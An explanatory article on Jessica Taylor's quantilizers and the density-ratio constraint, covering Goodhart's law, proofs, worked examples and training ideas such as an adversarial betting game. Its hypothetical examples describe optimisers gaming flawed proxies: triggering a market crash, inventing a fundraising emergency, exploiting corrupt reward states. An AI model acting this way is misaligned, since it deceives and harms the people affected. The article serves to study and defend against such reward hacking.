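# Quantilizers and the density-ratio constraint: limiting how far a policy may depart from a trusted distribution

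## The problem: optimising a score that leaves something out

A quantilizer is a design for an AI system that picks at random from the best few per cent of the actions a trusted source would produce, whereas a conventional design picks the single best action it can find. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI. The random choice caps the density ratio, which is how many times likelier an action is under the quantilizer than under the trusted source. Taylor also used the cap to decide when a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, should decline to answer.

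### Proxy utility and hidden cost

Economists and AI researchers commonly model a rational agent as an expected utility maximiser. Its utility function gives every outcome a number. For each action, the agent averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it takes the action with the highest average. The model works well as long as the utility function covers everything at stake. But people have to write that function or train a machine to learn it, and they usually leave something out. The system then pursues a proxy utility, which may differ from what its operators want.

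In the abstract that MIRI's *New paper* reprints, Taylor gives the example of a maximiser whose task is to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. Its utility function leaves out the crash, so a plan that wrecks the market ranks above one that leaves it intact but earns slightly less.

The hidden cost $c(a)$ is the harm from an action $a$ that the score leaves out. It is never negative. It can be defined as how much worse off the action leaves the operators, by their true utility, than doing nothing would, or zero if it leaves them no worse off. The operators do not know $c$, so they cannot subtract it from the score and maximise the result. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists two main technical obstacles: specifying the right objective, and avoiding harm from a system whose objective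 does not quite match its designers' intentions. Quantilizers address the second by limiting the damage a flawed score can do, without trying to correct the score.

### Why maximising makes the omission worse

Leaving even something small out of a score can cause serious problems when the score is maximised. Most profitable trades harm nobody, and profit may be a good guide to a trader's worth over the trades that people ordinarily make. But a maximiser compares every available action and picks the one with the highest score, and the highest-scoring actions are where a proxy is most likely to diverge from what it stands for.

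This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) applies the idea to the reward signals that train many AI systems, stating that total reward is a good measure of success only while the agent is not trying to optimise reward.

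The law covers several different failures. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that form part of the world they act on, describe four:

- Regressional: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the top scorers disappoint. A basketball coach who drafts by height alone gets a decent team, though a worse one than the general trend would predict for players that tall.
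- Causal: the correlation is real, but pushing on the proxy does not move the goal. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- Extremal: strong optimisation leads out of the range in which the correlation held and into a region where things behave very differently.
- Adversarial: some other agent manipulates the proxy.

They think these appear roughly in that order as optimisation gets stronger. The stock-market crash is an extremal case, which is the kind quantilizers are meant to address. Extremal cases are also hard to predict, because a weak optimiser may show no sign of the breakdown. For example, a trading program will look harmless as long as it can only place small orders.

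One possible remedy is to estimate the true utility better. A Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior probability for every possibility and updates on evidence, could in principle allow for the chance that a plan scores very highly because the score is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant accept this remedy for regressional failures, provided the computation is feasible and the prior fits the world. They doubt it works for extremal failures. The search has already selected plans that rate highly under that same prior, so a high rating is poor evidence that a plan is good. They expect human judgement to have the same weakness, in which case the difficulty would remain even for a system that judged values exactly as people do.

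### A distribution trusted on average

Taylor's alternative requires the operators to name a source of actions whose results they would find acceptable on average, but not to say which actions are bad. This source is the base distribution $\gamma$, which gives each action $a$ a probability $\gamma(a)$. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them.

Trusting $\gamma$ on average is much weaker than trusting everything in it. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who takes an apple at random will very probably get a sound one, without inspecting any. But if the rot has made the bad apple swell, someone who searches the same heap for the biggest apple will take the rotten one every time.

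Everitt and colleagues study an agent that works on this principle. It explores until it has visited every state, then randomly picks a state whose observed reward reaches a threshold, goes there and stays. In a few states, called corrupt, the observed reward is false. If corrupt states are a small enough fraction of the states, the agent's average shortfall from the best achievable reward is close to zero. A maximiser in the same environment could end up in a corrupt state permanently.

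### Expected cost, density ratio and distribution shift

The rest of the argument uses three quantities. A toy version of the trading example, with invented figures, illustrates the first two.

| Action | Probability under γ | Proxy utility (profit) | Hidden cost c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an index fund | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| Trade on company reports | 0.400 | 3 | 0 |
| Trade with borrowed money | 0.099 | 6 | 0 |
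| Flood the market with sham orders | 0.001 | 50 | 1,000 |

A policy's expected cost is the sum of each action's cost multiplied by its probability. Only the sham orders do any harm, and human traders place them with probability 0.001, so the expected cost under $\gamma$ is $0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 1$. The maximiser always places them because they have the top score, 50, so its expected cost is 1,000.

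The density ratio compares two distributions at a single point. If the system takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$, the ratio at $a$ is $p(a)/\gamma(a)$. (Some authors call it the likelihood ratio, and "density" is the term for probability over a continuum.) For the maximiser, the ratio at the sham orders is $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$, and its expected cost is also 1,000 times that of $\gamma$. A milder policy that placed sham orders with probability 0.002 would have a ratio of 2 there and an expected cost of 2.

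A large ratio is not harmful in itself. A system that always traded with borrowed money would have a ratio of about 10 at that action but no hidden cost. The operators cannot know this, because they cannot see the last column of the table. The only protection that does not depend on a guess is to apply the same cap to the ratio at every action. Let $B$, the ratio bound, be the largest ratio allowed. Then the expected cost is at most $B$ times that of $\gamma$ for any non-negative cost $c$. Conversely, if this limit holds for every non-negative cost, the ratio cannot exceed $B$ at any action, as the proof shows.

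The third notion, distribution shift, occurs when a system in use receives inputs from a different distribution than the one it was trained and checked on. Taylor's forum post *conservative classifiers* describes a program that learns to make moral judgements from human examples. Standard results in learning theory bound its errors on new questions if they come from the same distribution as the training questions. That guarantee no longer applies if the program was trained on ordinary moral problems and must then decide whether to tile the universe with tiny smiley faces.

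Suppose the program errs on 1 per cent of ordinary questions and 50 per cent of strange ones, and that strange questions make up 1 per cent of its training data. Its overall error rate in testing is only about 1.5 per cent. If strange questions make up 20 per cent of those it receives in use, the error rate rises to nearly 11 per cent, though the program has not changed. The density ratio for strange questions is 20. Anyone who can estimate how common such questions are in each setting can calculate this ratio without knowing how badly the program handles them.

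### Satisficing, and what quantilizing adds to it

The idea of aiming for good enough is much older than quantilizers. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), which studies repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs, defines satisficing as a relaxation of maximising that allows less risky decisions. A satisficing agent tries to perform above a given threshold. MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of this idea.

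The formal version, a quantilizer, also specifies how to choose among the actions that pass a threshold. If the threshold in the trading example is a profit of 5, trading with borrowed money and placing sham orders both pass, and an instruction to do well enough gives no reason to avoid sham orders. A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth of $\gamma$ chooses between the same two actions but keeps their relative probabilities, so it trades with borrowed money 99 times in 100 and places sham orders once. Its expected hidden cost is 10, compared with 1 for $\gamma$.

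That agrees with the limit MIRI reports, under which a quantilizer drawing from the best 10 per cent has at most 10 times the expected cost of $\gamma$, and one drawing from the best 1 per cent at most 100 times. In general $B = 1/q$, where $q$ is the fraction it draws from. The toy numbers also show that such a limit may give little protection. Expected profit rises from about 2.3 to 6.4 while expected cost rises from 1 to 10, so if both are in the same units, the operators would have done better to keep using $\gamma$. Because the bound is a multiple of the base distribution's own expected cost, even a small multiple can allow serious harm if that cost isn't small.

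An old objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to clear a threshold. MIRI replies that maximising need not be an effective way to quantilize, since a quantilizer will avoid handing over to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution $\gamma$. By the ratio bound, if $\gamma$ hands over once in a million decisions, a quantilizer drawing from the best 1 per cent does so at most once in ten thousand. Demski and Garrabrant are less comfortable, noting that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep its method of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents. Both points seem right. The protection depends entirely on such steps being rare under $\gamma$, so it would weaken in a setting where people routinely hand their decisions to powerful software.

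### The work of 2015 and 2016

Taylor devised the ratio bound before the quantilizer. By mid-July 2015 she had written a forum post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, about a machine that assembles burritos atom by atom and has only descriptions of good burritos to learn from. The machine could learn the distribution of these examples and sample from it. But suppose it can print only some configurations, and all of those happen to contain dangerous nanomachines. Restricting the learned distribution to printable configurations then makes a dangerous burrito certain, however improbable it was before the restriction.

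Taylor measured this danger in "bits of unnaturalness", the base-2 logarithm of the largest density ratio between the machine's distribution and the natural one. At three bits, the largest ratio is eight, so for any non-negative cost function the expected cost is at most eight times the natural one. The post acknowledged that a strict limit could paralyse the machine, because every new method of making burritos produces some that were unlikely under earlier methods, and the measure does not distinguish harmless novelties from harmful ones.

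Taylor posted "Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint" on 28 September 2015, according to the dates in *Quantilization*, an index of writing on the subject on the discussion site LessWrong. The constraint requires that, for every non-negative cost function, the policy's expected cost be at most $B$ times that of the base distribution. The main result, stated in the title, is that no policy obeying the constraint gets more proxy utility than a quantilizer. One of the post's closing questions was whether the same framework could yield classifiers that refuse unfamiliar inputs, and Taylor's answer was *conservative classifiers*. A further post, dated 9 January 2016, presented the quantilizer as a defence against Goodhart's law.

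The formal paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", appeared at a workshop at AAAI-16, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence. dblp lists it among the papers on AI, ethics and society presented in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016. In its announcement, MIRI acknowledged that much depends on how the designers specify $\gamma$, and that Taylor had shown ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. LessWrong's index still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

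### Two uses of one bound

In the first use, the system chooses actions. Its operators supply $\gamma$ and a bound $B$, and the system maximises proxy utility without making any action more than $B$ times as likely as it is under $\gamma$. The $q$-quantilizer with $q = 1/B$ does this.

In the second use, the inputs come from outside and the system does not choose them. It controls an acceptance policy $\pi$, which gives for each input $x$ the probability $\pi(x)$ that anyone acts on the classifier's output. The training distribution replaces $\gamma$, because the makers have checked that the classifier's errors do little harm on average there. That check offers little reassurance about an input that is far more common in use than in training, so the system should often abstain on such an input, at a known loss such as the time of the person who decides instead. A quantilizer limits the difference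 between two distributions that its own choices would create, whereas $\pi$ limits how much a difference that already exists between training and use affects decisions.

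## Why a limit on worst-case cost is a limit on the density ratio

Taylor's conservative cost constraint limits a policy's expected cost to $B$ times that of the base distribution $\gamma$, whatever the hidden cost $c$ may be. To write it as a formula, let $p(a)$ be the probability that the policy takes action $a$, and suppose for now that there are finitely many actions. The policy meets the constraint with ratio bound $B$ if

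$$\sum_a p(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; B\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) \qquad \text{for every } c \ge 0.$$

The constraint holds exactly when $p(a) \le B\gamma(a)$ at every action. Checking this takes one comparison per action and no knowledge of $c$, whereas nobody could check the infinitely many cost functions one at a time.

### The proof in both directions

If $p(a) \le B\gamma(a)$ for every action $a$, then multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ preserves the inequality, because the cost is never negative. Summing over all actions gives the constraint. The argument uses no other property of $c$, so it works for every cost function.

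If the cap fails at some action $a^*$, so that $p(a^*) > B\gamma(a^*)$, then the cost function that equals 1 at $a^*$ and 0 everywhere else breaks the constraint. The policy's expected cost is $p(a^*)$, which is more than $B$ times the expected cost of $\gamma$, $\gamma(a^*)$. Taylor's version sets the cost at $a^*$ to $1/\gamma(a^*)$, which makes the expected cost of $\gamma$ exactly 1 and the policy's expected cost equal to the density ratio at $a^*$.

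An example with invented figures illustrates the proof. A kitchen robot has three ways to make dinner, and $\gamma$ describes what human cooks do.

| Action | γ | p | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the usual recipe | 0.900 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Swap an ingredient | 0.099 | 0.3 | 3.03 |
| Add wild mushrooms | 0.001 | 0.2 | 200 |

If only the mushrooms are harmful, with a hidden cost of 1,000, the expected cost rises from 1 under $\gamma$ to 200 under $p$. If only swapping ingredients has that cost, the expected cost rises from 99 to 300, a factor of 3.03. If swapping an ingredient has a cost of 100 and the mushrooms have a cost of 1,000, it rises from 10.9 to 230, a factor of about 21. In general, the factor is an average of the density ratios, weighting each action by its share of the expected cost under $\gamma$. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the worst possible cost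 function puts all the cost on the action with the largest ratio.

To bring this robot within $B = 10$, its makers would have to reduce the probability of the mushrooms to at most 0.01. The cap on swapping an ingredient is 0.99, and the cap on the usual recipe is 9, which is no restriction because no probability exceeds 1. A ratio bound restricts only actions whose probability under $\gamma$ is below $1/B$. $B$ can't be less than 1, because the policy's probabilities would then sum to less than 1. At $B = 1$, the only policy allowed is $\gamma$ itself.

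The limit on expected cost depends on costs never being negative. Suppose $\gamma$ picks with equal chances between an action that loses 1 and an action that gains 1, so that its average loss is 0. A policy that always takes the losing action has a density ratio of only 2, yet its average loss is 1, which is more than any multiple of 0. A comment under *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor's burrito post, correctly objects that, in terms of utility, there is no bound on how much worse a quantilizer can do than an agent that acts at random. The constraint limits harm only when harm is counted separately, with gains entered as zero. This is a real weakness where ordinary actions have large effects of both kinds, as with butterfly effects.

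### The same limit for events and outcomes

Readers who find expected cost too abstract can put the constraint in terms of probabilities. For every set of actions $S$,

$$p(S) \le B\,\gamma(S).$$

Adding up the caps on the members of $S$ gives this inequality, and applying the inequality to single-member sets recovers the caps, so the event form is equivalent to the constraint. The event form is often more useful because there is usually more than one way to do a given kind of harm. Suppose a robot could poison a dinner in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in a million under $\gamma$, for a total probability of 0.001. A policy with $B = 10$ will poison the dinner with probability at most 0.01, whichever way it favours.

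The limit also applies to the results of actions. Let $c(a)$ be the chance that someone falls ill after action $a$. This is a valid cost function with values between 0 and 1, so illness is at most $B$ times as likely under the policy as under $\gamma$. This assumes that an action is equally likely to lead to illness whoever chooses it. If the family tastes a human cook's dishes before serving them but serves the robot's untasted, the same action leads to illness more often when the robot takes it, and a density ratio of at most $B$ no longer guarantees that illness is at most $B$ times as likely.

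The constraint does not limit how far a policy may lower an action's probability. A policy that never follows the usual recipe, swaps an ingredient with probability 0.99 and adds mushrooms with probability 0.01 has ratios of 0, 10 and 10, so it meets the constraint with $B = 10$, even though it never does what human cooks do nine times in ten. Operators who value the ordinary behaviour for its own sake have to count its absence as a cost of the other actions, and the bound allows that cost to grow up to tenfold.

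### Impossible actions and continuous choices

If $\gamma(a) = 0$, the cap $B\gamma(a)$ is zero however large $B$ is, and the policy may never take $a$. This is because, if $a$ is the only action with a cost, the expected cost under $\gamma$ is zero, and any policy that sometimes takes $a$ exceeds every multiple of zero. If operators estimate $\gamma$ by counting past human actions and assign zero to everything absent from the records, the system can do nothing new. The machine in the burrito post learns by Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that no real computer can carry out in full. Solomonoff induction never assigns probability zero to any configuration, so the machine's caps are always positive, but for most unfamiliar configurations they would be so small that the machine could hardly ever use those configurations.

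Continuous choices, such as an oven temperature, need a slight change in the proof. Every exact temperature has probability zero, so a cost at a single point contributes nothing to either side. The proof instead compares densities and puts the cost on the whole region where $p(x) > B\gamma(x)$. If the policy has a positive probability of choosing from that region, it breaks the constraint. Otherwise, exceeding the density bound there has no consequences and can be ignored. The event form needs no change.

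The bound can also be strict for continuous distributions. Suppose human cooks set the oven to temperatures that follow a normal distribution with mean 180 degrees and standard deviation 10. No finite $B$ permits a policy with the same spread and a mean of 190, even though the mean has moved by only one standard deviation. The density ratio is $e^{z-1/2}$, where $z$ counts standard deviations above 180, so it is 1.65 at 190 degrees, 33 at 220 and 245 at 240, and it grows without limit. A policy with mean 180 and standard deviation 5 has its largest ratio at 180 degrees, where it is 2. A small $B$ can therefore allow a policy to be more consistent than the cooks, but not to choose temperatures they rarely use much more often than they do.

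Information theorists call the logarithm of the largest ratio the Rényi divergence of order infinity. It belongs to a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another, which also includes KL divergence, the average of the log ratio. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) gives the order-infinity divergence as the logarithm of the supremum of the ratios for countable sets, and of the essential supremum, which ignores regions of probability zero, for continuous ones. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) proves a formula that obtains the same quantity on finite sets by optimising over functions. Taylor's equivalence has the same form, since the smallest workable $B$ is the largest ratio of expected costs over all cost functions. The measure was well established outside AI safety, and Taylor added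 the interpretation of those functions as harms that nobody has written down.

### The burrito machine

Let $F$ be the set of configurations that the machine in the burrito post can print. Restricting the learned distribution $\gamma$ to $F$ means dividing each printable configuration's probability by $\gamma(F)$, the total probability of all printable configurations. The density ratio is therefore $1/\gamma(F)$ at every printable configuration, and the unnaturalness is $-\log_2 \gamma(F)$ bits. This is three bits if one natural burrito in eight is printable, and about 20 bits if one in a million is.

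Restricting the machine to printable designs is dangerous to the extent that it removes harmless ones. Suppose that one in a billion burritos under $\gamma$ contains dangerous nanomachines, and that all of these are printable. If printable burritos make up an eighth of $\gamma$ and nearly all of them are harmless, the restriction raises the chance of a dangerous burrito to about eight in a billion. If harmless printable burritos are also only one in a billion, half of what the machine prints will be dangerous. The instruction is the same in both cases, and a machine that only samples from printable designs doesn't measure the difference between them. The number of bits is 3 in the first case and about 29 in the second.

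A comment under the post explains why having the machine copy one of its example burritos exactly would be a poor solution. Copying a burrito atom by atom requires nanotechnology, and the operators would rather the machine used dull methods such as farming and kitchen robots. They cannot easily forbid nanotechnology by name, because they would have to define it and could not foresee every variant. They can restrict the machine's tools, but then the machine probably could not reproduce any of the examples exactly.

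Raw improbability is also a poor measure of danger. The comment suggested searching for burritos with low information content, meaning high probability given some good recipes. The reply was that the arrangement of the atoms accounts for nearly all of a burrito's information, so the search would favour small, cold, crystalline burritos. Any particular burrito is extremely improbable when described atom by atom. The density ratio avoids this problem because the same improbability appears in both distributions and cancels.

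How many bits the operators should tolerate depends on the harm. The post's intuition that a one-in-a-million burrito is unlikely to be dangerous would make 20 bits acceptable. If $\gamma$ produces nanomachines once in $10^{30}$ burritos, multiplying that probability by a million still leaves a negligible risk. But if one human-made burrito in a million carries a lethal infection, 20 bits is enough to permit a machine that produces almost nothing but infected burritos.

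Adding examples can increase the machine's unnaturalness. Suppose the operators add new burritos to show that they welcome variety, but none of the new ones is printable. A smaller share of $\gamma$ then falls in the feasible set, so unnaturalness goes up. Taylor did not think the effect would be large unless the operators added a great many examples. Even if the new examples make up half of the new $\gamma$, no density ratio can more than double, so the increase is at most one bit. The post suggests raising the tolerance as examples are added.

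*The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a more awkward case. A distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of radioactive carbon-14 in the food chain, and every example burrito dates from that period. The radiation fades before the machine starts work, so no ordinary burrito matches the examples and the unnaturalness of the feasible set is infinite. The operators then allow the machine more options. Some of the examples contained scraps of tin foil, so $\gamma$ allows a little metal, and the machine can fill its burritos with nanomachines that filter out carbon-12. Doing so gives the burritos the right radioactivity and lowers their measured unnaturalness.

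Taylor asked in the comments whether burritos full of nanomachines would be very unnatural anyway. Armstrong agreed that they would be, though not ruled out as the normal ones were, and conceded that a better example might exist. The cap still excludes both kinds, because the nanomachine burritos' unnaturalness is enormous, though finite, and the normal ones' is infinite. A machine with any sensible fixed $B$ would print neither. The example is an argument against using the measure to rank options, since it ranks the nanomachine burritos above normal ones. It also shows that a biased sample can make the limit forbid an option because of an irrelevant detail, and that people who can see the forbidden burritos are fine will then press to relax the limit.

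### What "every cost function" buys, and its price

*Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* objects that the Bayesian remedy for a flawed score creates a similar problem, because the designer must specify the uncertainty correctly. It describes quantilization as a defence against an adversary who has limited power to deceive and may use all of it on one point.

Here the adversary chooses the cost function, but the expected cost under $\gamma$ can be at most 1. In the kitchen, it could assign a cost of about 1.1 to the usual recipe, 10.1 to swapping an ingredient, or 1,000 to the mushrooms, because actions that $\gamma$ rarely takes add little to the expected cost. If it chooses the mushrooms, a robot that adds them with probability 0.2 has an expected cost of 200. If the robot keeps every ratio at or below 10, its expected cost is at most 10, even if the adversary sees the whole policy before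 choosing. The operators need to estimate how much harm $\gamma$ does on average to set the adversary's limit, but they don't need to list the possible harms or assign them probabilities.

A limit on the density ratio restricts useful novelty as well as harmful novelty. Suppose human cooks use a pressure cooker for one in 10,000 dinners, and it is faster, cheaper and safe. With a three-bit limit, the robot may use it for at most eight in 10,000. Evidence that pressure cookers are safe makes no difference, because the cost constraint must also hold for the cost function on which they are lethal. A cleverer algorithm cannot avoid this, because it follows from the equivalence. Permitting an unusual but harmless action requires changing $\gamma$, raising $B$ for everything, or ruling out some cost functions.

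Operators already rule out some cost functions when they choose how finely to describe actions. If they merge "swap an ingredient" and "add wild mushrooms" into one action, "depart from the recipe", it has probability 0.1 under $\gamma$ and 0.5 under $p$. The largest density ratio then falls from 200 to 5, although the robot behaves exactly as before. A bound computed from the merged description covers only cost functions that treat the two departures alike, so it does not cover one that counts the mushrooms as more harmful. At the other extreme, describing actions down to the atom would probably distinguish nearly everything a robot cooks from nearly everything a person cooks, so a limit on the density ratio would forbid almost all of the robot's cooking.

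### Learnable costs and the betting game

A comment on Taylor's post of September 2015 proposed applying the constraint only to cost functions that a machine can compute efficiently and learn. It gave two practical obstacles to the full constraint. There seemed to be no tractable general algorithm for sampling from the required distribution, and it was unclear how to train a system to meet a condition on all cost functions, since the designers have no access to that objective. Under the narrower constraint, the designers could train the policy and a worst-case cost function in parallel, for instance by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks.

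A reply pointed out that if $q = 1/B$ is not too small, one can draw samples from the base distribution and evaluate them. It also suggested an adversarial game, borrowed from the commenter's own writing on mimicry, in which one system acts and another bets, at some odds, that the action came from the AI and not from the base distribution. The commenter answered that this was the intended proposal for cases where drawing about $1/q$ samples would take too long and the AI has to search.

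The exchange left the odds open, but one way of setting them reproduces the constraint exactly. In each round a fair coin decides whether the action comes from the policy or from $\gamma$. The bettor sees the action $a$ and stakes any amount $s(a) \ge 0$ on the policy. It wins $s(a)$ if the action did come from the policy, and loses $B\,s(a)$ if it came from $\gamma$. Its expected profit is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\sum_a p(a)\,s(a) - B\sum_a \gamma(a)\,s(a)\Big].$$

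The bettor's average profit is positive exactly when the policy violates the constraint for the cost function $c = s$. A bettor free to choose any stakes can therefore make money if and only if some density ratio exceeds $B$. Against the original kitchen robot with $B = 10$, staking 1 on mushrooms and nothing on other dinners earns an average of 0.095 per round. Once the robot lowers the probability of mushrooms to 0.01, that bet breaks even. Training the policy to earn a high proxy utility while leaving the bettor no profit would enforce the limit without anyone having to specify what is wrong with mushrooms.

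At $B = 1$ the odds are even and the game becomes one of pure imitation. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a version with a human, an AI and an evaluator that learns to guess which of them produced a given output. The AI gains a point when the evaluator guesses wrong and loses one when it guesses right. The essay adds that the human adapts too, always completing the task but in a way the evaluator is likely to mistake for the AI's. Training fails if the two have no behaviour in common, for example if the human can move only by walking and the AI only by crawling. For the burrito machine, cooks would make burritos in a way a kitchen robot could, which would move the base distribution towards the feasible set and lower the unnaturalness without loosening the limit. This is an attractive answer to the paralysis problem, at least for tasks that people can do.

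The same essay argues that such a game would discourage catastrophes. A human is very unlikely to cause one, so an evaluator able to recognise a catastrophic action would take it as strong evidence that the AI was responsible. The argument is sound, but it depends on the evaluator being able to recognise such actions. Taylor's constraint doesn't require anyone to recognise them, whereas a trained bettor protects only against harms that its stakes can track. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* discusses an older algorithm, by Abbeel and Ng, in which the evaluator is a linear classifier, a program that judges behaviour by a weighted sum of features. When the learner succeeds, there is some random mixture of its strategies that no such classifier can distinguish from the demonstrator's. If the features are saltiness, cooking time and price, the result covers any cost that is a weighted sum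 of those three, but not the harm from a poison that changes none of them.

Even a bettor that could recognise every harm has to learn from samples, and those samples may not include a rare action. Suppose an action has probability $10^{-12}$ under $\gamma$ and $10^{-6}$ under the policy, so its density ratio is a million. The chance that it appears among 100,000 of the policy's actions is about one in ten. A bettor trained on those actions will most likely have no reason to bet on it, and the policy will pass with $B = 10$. If the action's hidden cost is $10^{12}$, its contribution to the expected cost is 1 under $\gamma$ and a million under the policy.

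## How a quantilizer chooses

Many policies satisfy a ratio bound of $B$, including the base distribution $\gamma$. The $q$-quantilizer, with $q = 1/B$, is the one with the highest expected proxy utility. To construct it, a designer ranks the actions by proxy utility and, starting from the top, gives each action as much probability as the bound allows until the probabilities sum to 1.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a system raises money for a charity. The trusted distribution $\gamma$ is based on the habits of human fundraisers. The proxy utility $U$ is the money raised, in thousands of pounds, and the hidden cost is the damage to the charity in the same units.

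| Action | γ | Proxy utility U | Hidden cost c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the usual letter | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Send a letter with a photograph | 0.30 | 2 | 0 |
| Telephone past donors | 0.19 | 4 | 0 |
| Invent an emergency | 0.01 | 100 | 150 |

At $q = 0.5$, no action may be more than twice as likely as it is among human fundraisers. The invented emergency gets its full allowance of 0.02, telephoning gets 0.38, and the photograph gets 0.60. These add up to 1, so the usual letter gets nothing. At $q = 0.1$, the allowances are ten times $\gamma$. The invented emergency gets 0.10, and telephoning gets the remaining 0.90, which is less than half its allowance of 1.9.

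### The definition, with ties

For any action $a$, let $H(a)$ be the probability under $\gamma$ of an action that scores higher than $a$, and let $T(a)$ be the probability of an action that scores exactly the same, counting $a$ itself. The $q$-quantilizer takes $a$ with probability

$$Q_q(a)=\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } H(a)+T(a)\le q,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } H(a)\ge q,\\[2pt] \dfrac{q-H(a)}{T(a)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

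The last case applies to actions that straddle the edge of the top fraction. For telephoning at $q = 0.1$, $H$ is 0.01 and $T$ is 0.19, so telephoning gets $0.09/0.19$ of its allowance, which gives the 0.90 found above.

$U(a)$ is an average over the action's possible outcomes. A gala dinner that raises 8 half the time and nothing otherwise therefore has a value of 4, the same as telephoning.

Definitions differ slightly in how they treat ties. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shares the available probability among tied actions in proportion to $\gamma$, as the formula above does. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, orders them arbitrarily and gives each as much probability as the cap allows before moving to the next. Suppose human fundraisers telephone in the morning with probability 0.10 and in the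 evening with probability 0.09, and both actions score 4. At $q = 0.1$, sharing gives the two actions about 0.47 and 0.43, while filling the morning calls first gives them 0.90 and 0. Both methods respect the cap and earn the same proxy utility, but sharing seems preferable because it keeps the density ratio of the morning calls at 4.7 instead of 9.

A 1-quantilizer copies $\gamma$. As $q$ shrinks, the quantilizer approaches a maximiser that considers only actions $\gamma$ sometimes produces. In the fundraising example, it becomes that maximiser at $q = 0.01$, where the allowance for the invented emergency reaches 1. For values of $q$ in between, MIRI describes the agent as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

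### Why no other policy does better

Suppose a policy obeys the caps but sometimes sends a photograph while telephoning is still below its cap. Moving a probability of 0.01 from the photograph to the telephone breaks no cap and raises the expected score by 0.02. A similar swap improves any policy that takes a lower-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap. The best policy must therefore fill the caps in order of score, starting with the highest, so it is the quantilizer, except that probability may be divided differently among actions with equal scores.

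Taylor's 2016 paper combines this result with the limit on hidden cost in two theorems, which Carey restates. They assume that ordinary behaviour does little hidden harm, meaning that the expected hidden cost under $\gamma$ is at most some number $\varepsilon$. The guarantee theorem gives a lower limit on the quantilizer's true expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U-c]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U]-\frac{\varepsilon}{q}.$$

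By the optimality theorem, a policy whose largest density ratio is $1/q$ can have no better guarantee of true expected value than the $q$-quantilizer. A hidden cost within the same limit can fall entirely on the action with the largest ratio, and the policy then loses $\varepsilon/q$. By the swap argument, the policy earns no more proxy utility than the quantilizer, so this loss brings its true expected value down to the quantilizer's guarantee or lower. A policy that ever takes an action absent from $\gamma$ has no guarantee.

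These theorems are also the reason the agent has to choose at random. A policy that always takes the same action $a$ has a density ratio of $1/\gamma(a)$ at $a$. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the true average in the fundraising example, always sending the usual letter has a guaranteed value of $1 - 1.5/0.5 = -2$. The guaranteed value is $-3$ for always sending the photograph, about $-3.9$ for always telephoning, and $-50$ for always inventing an emergency, compared with 1.72 for the 0.5-quantilizer. Carey points out that an agent has the same weakness if it picks the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behaviour. When the actions form a continuum, each has probability zero under $\gamma$, so this agent's possible loss is unlimited however heavily the sum weights resemblance.

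Both theorems assume that the score leaves out no benefits. Carey extends the guarantee to cases where an action may have an unlisted benefit of up to $m$, but the guarantee then falls by a further $m(1-q)/q$ because these benefits can offset harm in the average under $\gamma$. If the usual letter builds goodwill that the score omits, the other actions can do more damage before that average passes $\varepsilon$, and the 0.5-quantilizer, which never sends the usual letter, gets none of the goodwill. At $q = 0.5$ the reduction equals $m$, so if $m$ is more than 0.36, copying $\gamma$ is the safer choice, with its guarantee of 1.36.

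If unlisted benefits have no limit but unlisted harms do, Carey shows that the best guarantee comes from either copying $\gamma$ or maximising, not from anything in between. If neither has a limit, only an exact copy of $\gamma$ has any guarantee. The case for quantilizing therefore depends on the belief that the operators may have left out harms but have not left out large benefits.

### Choosing q

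The fundraising example shows what is at stake in the choice of $q$.

| q | Usual letter | Photograph | Telephone | Invented emergency | Expected proxy utility | Expected hidden cost | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy γ) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 2.86 | 1.5 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 4.72 | 3 | 1.72 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 8.80 | 7.5 | 1.30 |
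| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 13.60 | 15 | −1.40 |
| 0.01 (maximise) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 150 | −50 |

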